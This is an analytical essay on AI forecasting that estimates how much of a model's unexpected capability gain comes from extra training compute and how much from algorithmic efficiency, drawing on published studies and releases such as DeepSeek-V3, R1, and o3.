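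The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If labs with better methods also train larger models, for example, some of the benefit of their methods can appear in the fit as an effect of size. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, discusses this problem in an overview he wrote for Epoch AI. He reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the bias could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

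*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models and a different method. It first measures how steeply capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same. It then subtracts the contribution of compute from the capability of each frontier model and measures how fast the remainder grows. On the paper's scale, where GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, the remainder grew by about 0.297 units a year. The average slope was 0.168 units for each increase in compute by a factor of e (about 2.72), so the annual gain in efficiency was

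e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The estimated yearly gain in efficiency depends heavily on the slope of capability against compute. The slope from the first LLaMA family gives 5× a year, Llama 2's gives 4× and Llama 3.1's gives 20×, and the 95% intervals together span 1× to 50×. A flatter slope raises the estimate because more of the past improvement is then due to methods, and because matching each unit of that improvement would have taken more compute.

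The three families differ much less in their yearly capability gains at constant compute, which range from 0.26 to 0.40 units. A forecaster who only wants to update last year's expectation for the same amount of compute can use those figures and avoid much of the uncertainty. Otherwise, the slope and the rate should come from the same fit. Llama 3.1's slope was about 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, so its 20× rate equals about 10 points a year. Combining the 20× rate with the average slope of 11 would give 14.

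The paper also gives other estimates. Drawing one line through all models with known compute gives only 2.7× a year at the frontier, because the line's slope includes some of the progress in methods. A regression on compute and release date gives 20×, but compute grew and methods improved together for so long that it can't separate their effects well.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The compute needed to reach an old capability can fall much faster than methods improve at the frontier. A developer who wants to match last year's best model knows it can be done, can copy whatever its makers published, and can often train on text the older model wrote. Anyone with reliable compute figures can observe this catch-up progress directly. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well last year's methods would have done with this year's largest compute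 budget, and labs rarely use that much compute on old methods.

According to a late-2025 analysis, catch-up progress might be about 60× a year. The analysis used Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes was 57× a year and the median was 16×. Epoch AI reports that the analysis's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

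The analysis omits many closed models because, as its author acknowledged, nobody had good estimates of their compute. At one capability level, the line starts with Grok 3, which had a very large training run. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached that level earlier and may have used less compute, in which case the line should start lower and fall less steeply. But missing models can also hide progress, if a closed lab later reached the level with less compute than any model in the data.

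A critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the result, but removing both lowers the weighted average only to 44× and barely changes the median. But the average depends heavily on one capability level with a slope of 30,000× a year, and would be about 25× without it. The median is therefore the better summary, and it is several times higher than the usual threefold estimate.

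Comparing a single pair of models can be even more misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, a fivefold gain each month would be a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million times. More likely, xAI's methods were less efficient than OpenAI's. The paper also fitted lines at fixed capability levels, as the late-2025 analysis did, and found a median gain of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

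A small model that matches last year's leading model with a tenth of the compute is therefore not very surprising as an efficiency gain. A tenfold efficiency gain in a year by a lab training at the largest scale would be more surprising.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied both the frontier and the smaller models below it. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. Many of the models are variants of one another, since 770 come from 211 base models.

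The regression predicts the log-odds of a model's score, which is the logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

The model effect is what remains after the regression accounts for compute, date and developer. The effect of ten times as much compute is 0.789, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.789 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The date effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so shared progress in methods since the first period, October 2022 to September 2023, was equivalent to using 10<sup>0.692 / 0.789</sup> = 7.5 times as much compute.

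The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, which works out to roughly 3.5× a year. But the effect for the period in between was 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's. All of the measured progress came between the first period and the second, so these data only weakly support a steady annual rate.

The study then uses Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among its causes. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, shared progress about 7%, and company effects 14%. Differences between individual models account for the remaining 47%. Among the major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. The paper summarizes company effects as 14–18% of the variation, though they reach 34% in one of its smaller samples.

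Some companies got far more out of their compute than others. Relative to small developers, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for the leading closed labs are too uncertain to show much. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 550 times.

Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186 times. Some of this variation must come from specialization, benchmark noise and errors in the compute figures, but knowing which lab built a model still does little to predict its efficiency.

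The study also compares the best early model with the best late one. A second comparison is between the first model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, and the smallest later one to do so. The last five rows are in log-odds, and the first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
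|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain at the frontier, although the paper puts its share of frontier performance at 80–90%. Below the frontier, shared progress and company methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or a nearly 8,000-fold cut when the researchers included small developers.

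The frontier result relies on some doubtful compute figures. The study's figures for large closed models come from a website's estimates, which the researchers describe as highly uncertain. It puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, and the regression stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from +2.9 to +2.2. The model effect would change from −1.3 to −0.6, so GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient.

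The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that website, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best late model. They put its compute at 10<sup>25.8</sup> FLOP, the figure you get by counting all of its parameters instead of only the active ones. With that corrected, compute contributes about +0.5 instead of +1.5, out of a total gain of 1.8. The same error would make DeepSeek's methods look worse than they are, and may be why its company effect is so small. Compute surely explains a lot of the progress at the frontier, but these data don't establish that it explains 80–90%.

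### Shares of progress and shares of a surprise

A forecaster can't work out how to divide a surprise from compute's share of past progress, even if that share is measured perfectly. Suppose the forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold and efficiency threefold over a year, and both do. Compute accounts for 59% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, but there is no surprise. If efficiency instead grows sixfold while compute grows fivefold as expected, all of the surprise comes from efficiency, even though compute still accounts for 47% of the progress.

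How much of the variation between models each factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. If every lab had used the same amount, compute would have explained none of the differences in scores, even though a tenfold increase would still have raised scores just as much.

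GPT-4.5 shows that the two questions can have very different answers. In the study's figures, compute explains more than all of GPT-4.5's gain over Llama 2 70B, and its model effect is strongly negative. Someone who knew how much compute it used and believed those figures should have expected a better model.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Some methods, such as multi-query attention, help more as models grow. To compare tokens, a language model keeps information about the earlier ones in memory, with a separate copy for each of many parallel calculations. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting those calculations share one copy. According to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important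 as models grew, and Google used it in PaLM. In Josephson's tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it did not improve training efficiency.

Three other improvements helped even at that size, and together they had the same effect as using 3.5 times as much compute. One of them, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so the gain measured in FLOP was probably smaller.

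The transformer is a much larger example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers with LSTMs, the older design, by training small versions of both on the same data. With about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. At a lower loss, which took a transformer about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to reach, it was 26 times as efficient.

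The paper fits a power law to each design, with a loss of 1.9 that no amount of training can remove:

- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>
- Modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C<sup>−0.093</sup>

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the range of the experiments.

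| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6× |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37× |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 540× |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7,900× |

A forecaster who has seen tests at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP might assume that a transformer is always worth 37 times as much compute as an LSTM. If a lab then trains a transformer with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the forecaster will expect it to match an LSTM trained with 3.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but it will match one trained with 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The lab's methods will look 15 times as efficient as expected, but the apparent gain comes entirely from running the same method with 1,000 times as much compute as in the tests.

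The paper argues that much of the measured progress since 2012 came about this way. It estimates a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM at 2025 compute levels. The switch to transformers contributed 846×, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed nearly 10×. Together these make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes the researchers tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, together contributed less than 10×.

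The better balance also matters more at larger scales. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that labs should put most of their extra compute into larger models rather than more data. By the paper's formula, following that advice wasted almost no compute at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP it took about 7 times as much as necessary. The formula uses DeepMind's original Chinchilla constants. With the corrected constants, the factor at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is about 4 instead of 7, which barely changes the 91%.

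The extrapolation is a bigger worry. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the paper extends its curves across more than five powers of ten. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP held fixed, gives estimates of the total gain at 2023 compute that range from 485× to 35,860×. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. In every version they tried, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress.

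There is little evidence on whether the effect of additional compute has changed for recent models. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 in log-odds between the first period and the last, but the change was well within the margin of error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the effect stays constant because there wasn't enough data to test this.

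The measured rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow with the frontier. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at 2× that of ordinary transformers throughout, which is no growth at all. A forecaster should therefore compare a new model with recent models that use similar methods, and be suspicious of an efficiency surprise that appears only when a lab trains far beyond the scale of earlier tests.

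### Better data or better algorithms

Improvements to algorithms may not explain most of the gain. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, commission material from experts and generate synthetic data for the skills they want. Ho's overview for Epoch AI argues that these changes in data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. If methods had improved 10× a year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the differences between the two models' designs are unlikely to explain a gain that large.

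Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

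At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching to the newer data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times. The researchers describe these gains as mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains in efficiency should multiply to about 44×, and using both improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or only 15× over six years.

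The share of the gain attributed to data therefore depends on which change is counted first. Counting data first attributes 12× to data and 1.25× to the recipe, while counting the recipe first attributes 4× to data and 3.7× to the recipe. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives about 7× for data and about 2× for the recipe, so data still account for around 70% of the gain.

That is much less certain at the frontier, where the largest training runs use more than ten million times as much compute. Small models have little capacity, so clean data probably help them more. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering can leave too little, so it has to be trained on the same pages repeatedly. Many design improvements are also meant to keep large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. The benchmarks also favor data that resemble ordinary English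 web pages. The Pile, a dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText.

These results are consistent with the evidence on transformers. Patel and Han began in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. A comparison like this leaves out the biggest change in design, so it will tend to attribute more of the gains to data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* includes that change but trains every model on the same data, and such a study can attribute gains only to design.

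Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and took about 3% of the compute to train. Counting only the smaller model's compute gives a gain of more than 30×, but most of that gain came from compute Google had already used to train BERT.

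Distillation can explain a lot of catch-up progress, but it is a less convincing explanation at the frontier, where there may be no stronger model to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded known distilled models from its main estimate and still found efficiency gains of 6× a year, compared with 5× when it included them. This is only partial evidence that distillation didn't drive the result, because labs often don't say whether they used it, and some frontier models may have learned from larger ones that their developers never released.

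Algorithmic efficiency includes gains from both data and design, so the source of a gain often doesn't matter when measuring a surprise. It matters more when estimating the expected rate of improvement. If a lab has just bought or generated an unusually good dataset, a forecaster should expect the lab to make more than an average year's progress.

### Choosing a rate

The estimates are easier to compare with what each one measures alongside.

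| Source | What it measures | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models, slope from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same paper | Frontier models, slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Late-2025 analysis | Catching up to fixed capability levels | 16× (median) | 2–200× |
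| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5× | not given |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gain over LSTMs as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.2× | very wide |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgment) | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2–50× |

A threefold rate is still defensible for pretraining alone, but it is probably too low for the capability of finished models, because labs now gain so much from reinforcement learning and other later stages. A rate between 3× and 10× seems reasonable for a frontier release, and higher rates are plausible for a small model catching up to an old one.

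The uncertainty matters as much as the central figure. The worked example gave efficiency a standard deviation of 0.2 in powers of ten, which suits a forecaster who knows a lab's recent models well. Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× implies about 0.55. Using 0.55 lowers compute's share of the fourfold surprise from 69% to 23%. Without outside evidence about compute, the best estimate of the split is then 1.4× from compute and 2.9× from efficiency.

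## Compute spent outside the main training run

How much of a surprise analysts attribute to compute investment also depends on what they count as compute. For most models, they count only pretraining. Other compute goes into a finished model, and if it grows faster than forecasters expect, the model's methods will look better than they are.

Leaving out compute spent outside the main training run doesn't change the compute surprise if that compute stays proportional to the main run. For example, if labs always spend an extra 10% on some later stage, counting it raises both expected and actual compute by 10%. But the proportions have shifted a lot since 2024, mostly because of reasoning models.

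| Left out of a pretraining total | Does the omission make extra compute look like efficiency? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Yes, and by more as its share of training grows |
| Generated training data | Yes, especially if the lab discards most of what it generates |
| A larger model that teaches a smaller one | Yes, often by a large factor for the smaller model |
| Failed runs and experiments | Partly: the methods they lead to really are better, but finding them took compute |
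| Inference compute | Yes, if the model does more work per answer than the models it is compared with |

### Experiments and failed runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with the part spent on the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute per dollar of final run |
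|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their totals when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each total to the models released one quarter later, since labs spend the money some months before a release. They estimated the cost of each training run by converting its estimated FLOP into chip-hours, assuming 15–35% utilization for pretraining, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different input values to measure the uncertainty in the result.

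MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without it the share is 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes research on video. The article also gives two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the text and 1–10% in the appendix. The shares are of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

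Experiments differ from the other omissions because they don't train the released model. They show the lab what works, and a rival that learns the results can skip them. A better recipe found this way is a real gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who knows that a lab has doubled its experiments should expect more such gains. Suppose a lab's final run is as large as expected, but final runs have fallen from 20% of its research compute to 10%. The lab's total research compute is then twice what a forecaster who assumed 20% would have expected, and counting only the final run would miss this surprise.

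Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

### Generated data and larger teachers

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If a lab generates training text with a model the same size as the one being trained and keeps all of it, generation adds about a third to the compute used to train on that text. If the lab keeps one sample in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

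When the teacher is another company's model, the student's developer may not know the teacher's compute either. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 after a reinforcement-learning stage of roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than 1% of what its base model took to pretrain. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, that share was under 0.01%. But as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out, both models had first learned from reasoning examples from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's model, o3-mini for Microsoft's). As with DistilBERT, ignoring the teacher's compute makes the student's methods look too good, but counting all of it makes them look too bad because the teacher had other uses.

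Counting only the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pretraining understates the compute behind even DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, V3 learned partly from an early version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on an older model.

### The faster trend since September 2024

Epoch AI's rates of 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models are the slopes of two straight lines. One runs through the ten non-reasoning models that set a new high, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the other through the 13 reasoning models that did so, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models.

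To test whether progress had really sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- the ECI
- the time horizon from the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted less accurately than curves that allowed for acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were the most accurate overall. Several other accelerating curves were nearly as accurate, so the new rate can't be determined precisely from these tests.

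WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup labs haven't been training for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no control group.

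A bigger difficulty in dividing the surprise is that labs increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and the use of written-out reasoning within the same few months. The tests can show when the change happened, but not which of these caused it.

The earlier rate of 6 points a year may also have been unusually slow. The 12.9 points a year calculated above, from a slope of 11 points per tenfold increase and typical growth in compute and efficiency, is much closer to the later rate of 14. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that few companies had released, and kept in service, a model with much more training compute than GPT-4. If compute at the frontier was nearly flat, 6 points a year implies that efficiency improved about 3.5× a year, an ordinary rate. Some of the apparent acceleration could then be a return to normal growth in compute.

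### Better training, more compute or longer answers

DeepSeek-R1 is the best case for separating these causes, because DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3. R1 came out 25 days later and scored 139.7 on the ECI, against 133.1 for V3. That 6.6-point gap is equivalent to about four times the effective compute.

Reinforcement-learning compute explains very little of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, took 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the pretraining time. Epoch AI gives a much higher figure for R1, about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or 20% of pretraining. Epoch's figure can't be right unless R1's run was far longer than R1-Zero's, because 100,000 H800-hours at full 16-bit speed provide only 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

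The real number of operations was probably far below even that. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating practice answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. At 5–20% utilization, R1-Zero's chip-hours come to 0.5–2% of V3's pretraining FLOP. The rest of the fourfold gain must come from better training or longer answers.

Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, then estimated that the older model would have needed around 10× as much pretraining compute to match it. Individual results ranged from 1× to 100×. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain, or 3.2×.

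Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If so, the 10× gain divides roughly into 1.2× from extra training compute, 2.6× from better training and 3.2× from longer answers. A forecaster who counts only pretraining compute would attribute the whole gain to efficiency.

This probably gives longer answers too little credit. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain credited to training also came from extra inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the first gains came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. But the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Longer answers helped because the new training taught models to use them, so the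 split of credit between training and inference compute depends partly on which is counted first.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At these rates, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, and going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

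Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile early on because it started so small that even large increases added little to total training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two stages were equal for Grok 4.

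Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the charts have few points, and that better training methods can make the curve steeper. I find the last point the most important for forecasting, and Khatri and colleagues' experiments support it.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods on mathematics problems. The share of problems a model solved followed an S-curve as reinforcement-learning compute grew:

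gain = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the compute, C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the run's results at 100,000.

Some changes to the method only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner, and a compute multiplier describes these well. Other changes raised the ceiling, such as more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which lifted it from 52% to 61%. No multiplier can express the efficiency gain at a score of 55%, because the older version would never reach that score with any amount of compute.

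The value of reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

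For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A forecaster who counted only pretraining over that range would mistake reinforcement learning's larger share for a 1.4× gain in efficiency. If large labs follow the same pattern, this error will grow with their budgets.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted results well in two video games with up to 100 times more compute, but only after converting raw scores into Elo ratings. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

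Adding reinforcement-learning FLOP to pretraining FLOP assumes that an operation counts the same in both. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that in reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may give the model one pass-or-fail result per million tokens, each operation yields about a millionth as much information as in pretraining. This is a good reason to report the two amounts separately as well as their sum, although an operation's usefulness need not be proportional to the information it yields.

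### Comparing models at equal cost per task

An analyst can control for inference compute by running each model at several effort levels, plotting score against cost per task, and comparing the models' scores at the same cost.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort on a set of coding tasks, Astra cost about the same per task and scored 67, two points higher than Sol. It used a third of the tokens, at 2.5 times the price per token. If each Astra token took no more than three times as much compute as a Sol token, Astra used no more inference compute than Sol, and the two-point gain must come from training. The comparison doesn't show whether that gain came from more training compute or better methods. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the two models tied and Astra cost more.

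One can also hold the score fixed and compare the cost of reaching it. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of a given score falls 13× a year across five benchmarks. Yet *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A gain in the best available score can therefore cost much more, even while earlier scores get cheaper to reach.

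Cost is only a rough stand-in for compute. Google's Gemini 4 Neon costs 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon while writing about 15% more tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) attributes the saving entirely to lower token prices. A discount can even reverse which of two models costs less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score at $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, but Argon would cost $3.98 without its launch discount. Argon also wrote more than twice as many tokens as Astra. Analysts should report token counts and undiscounted prices alongside cost.

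### Reporting a split

Anyone who reports a split should state which compute they counted, then repeat the calculation with a broader definition of compute. Expected compute and the reference model's compute need to be counted the same way as the new model's. Otherwise, broadening the definition will create a compute surprise by itself.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much this can matter. It came out four months after o1 and scored 4.4 points higher on the ECI, equivalent to using 2.5 times as much effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, four months of ordinary progress account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of 1.7 unexplained.

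SemiAnalysis says in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, which would mean they had the same pretraining compute. Redwood Research thought o3 more likely used GPT-4.1. OpenAI indicated that o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, but didn't give the amounts. Ord illustrates the increase as a rise from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4, which would put it nearer 100%.

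The table shows the split for a forecaster who expected o3 to use the same compute as o1.

| Compute counted | Compute surprise | Efficiency surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | none | 1.7× |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, rising from 1% to 10% of pretraining | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, rising from 10% to 100% of pretraining | 1.8× | none |

Uncertainty in the two ECI scores could raise or lower the efficiency figures by a factor of about 1.5, and no row includes compute used for inference or experiments. A fair report on o3 would give an efficiency surprise of 1.7× if it counts only pretraining compute, and between none and 1.6× if it also counts reinforcement learning.

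## Four releases compared with what was expected

For o3, the split between compute and efficiency depended on how much reinforcement learning one counted and how much of it OpenAI had done. The four cases below cover the same quantities for better-known releases: the compute outsiders expected, the compute the developer used, the score that compute should have produced, and the model's actual score. Where training compute is known, the expected scores are based on the earlier figures of 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency per year.

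### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Many commentators compared V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, and concluded that frontier AI no longer needed many chips.

That comparison set the rental cost of one training run against companies' total spending, which includes the kind of research and experiments that DeepSeek's figure leaves out. DeepSeek had also published the $5.6 million figure with V3, a month before the market reacted to it.

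V3's compute should hardly have surprised anyone who followed DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens, or about 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If DeepSeek's compute had grown at the usual fivefold annual rate, its next model would have used about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. V3 used 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is 1.2 times as much. People were surprised because they assumed that a model this capable must have come from a training run near the frontier, where the trend was above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

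So nearly all of the surprise was about efficiency, and the size of that surprise depends on which model V3 is compared with. The largest Llama 3.1 model came out five months earlier. Scaling its score down to V3's compute and adding five months of progress gives an expected score of about 120. V3 scored 133, which makes its methods look 17 times as efficient as expected. The figure falls to six times if V3 is compared with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is closer to it in compute. Either way, someone who knew only the models with published training details had good reason to be impressed.

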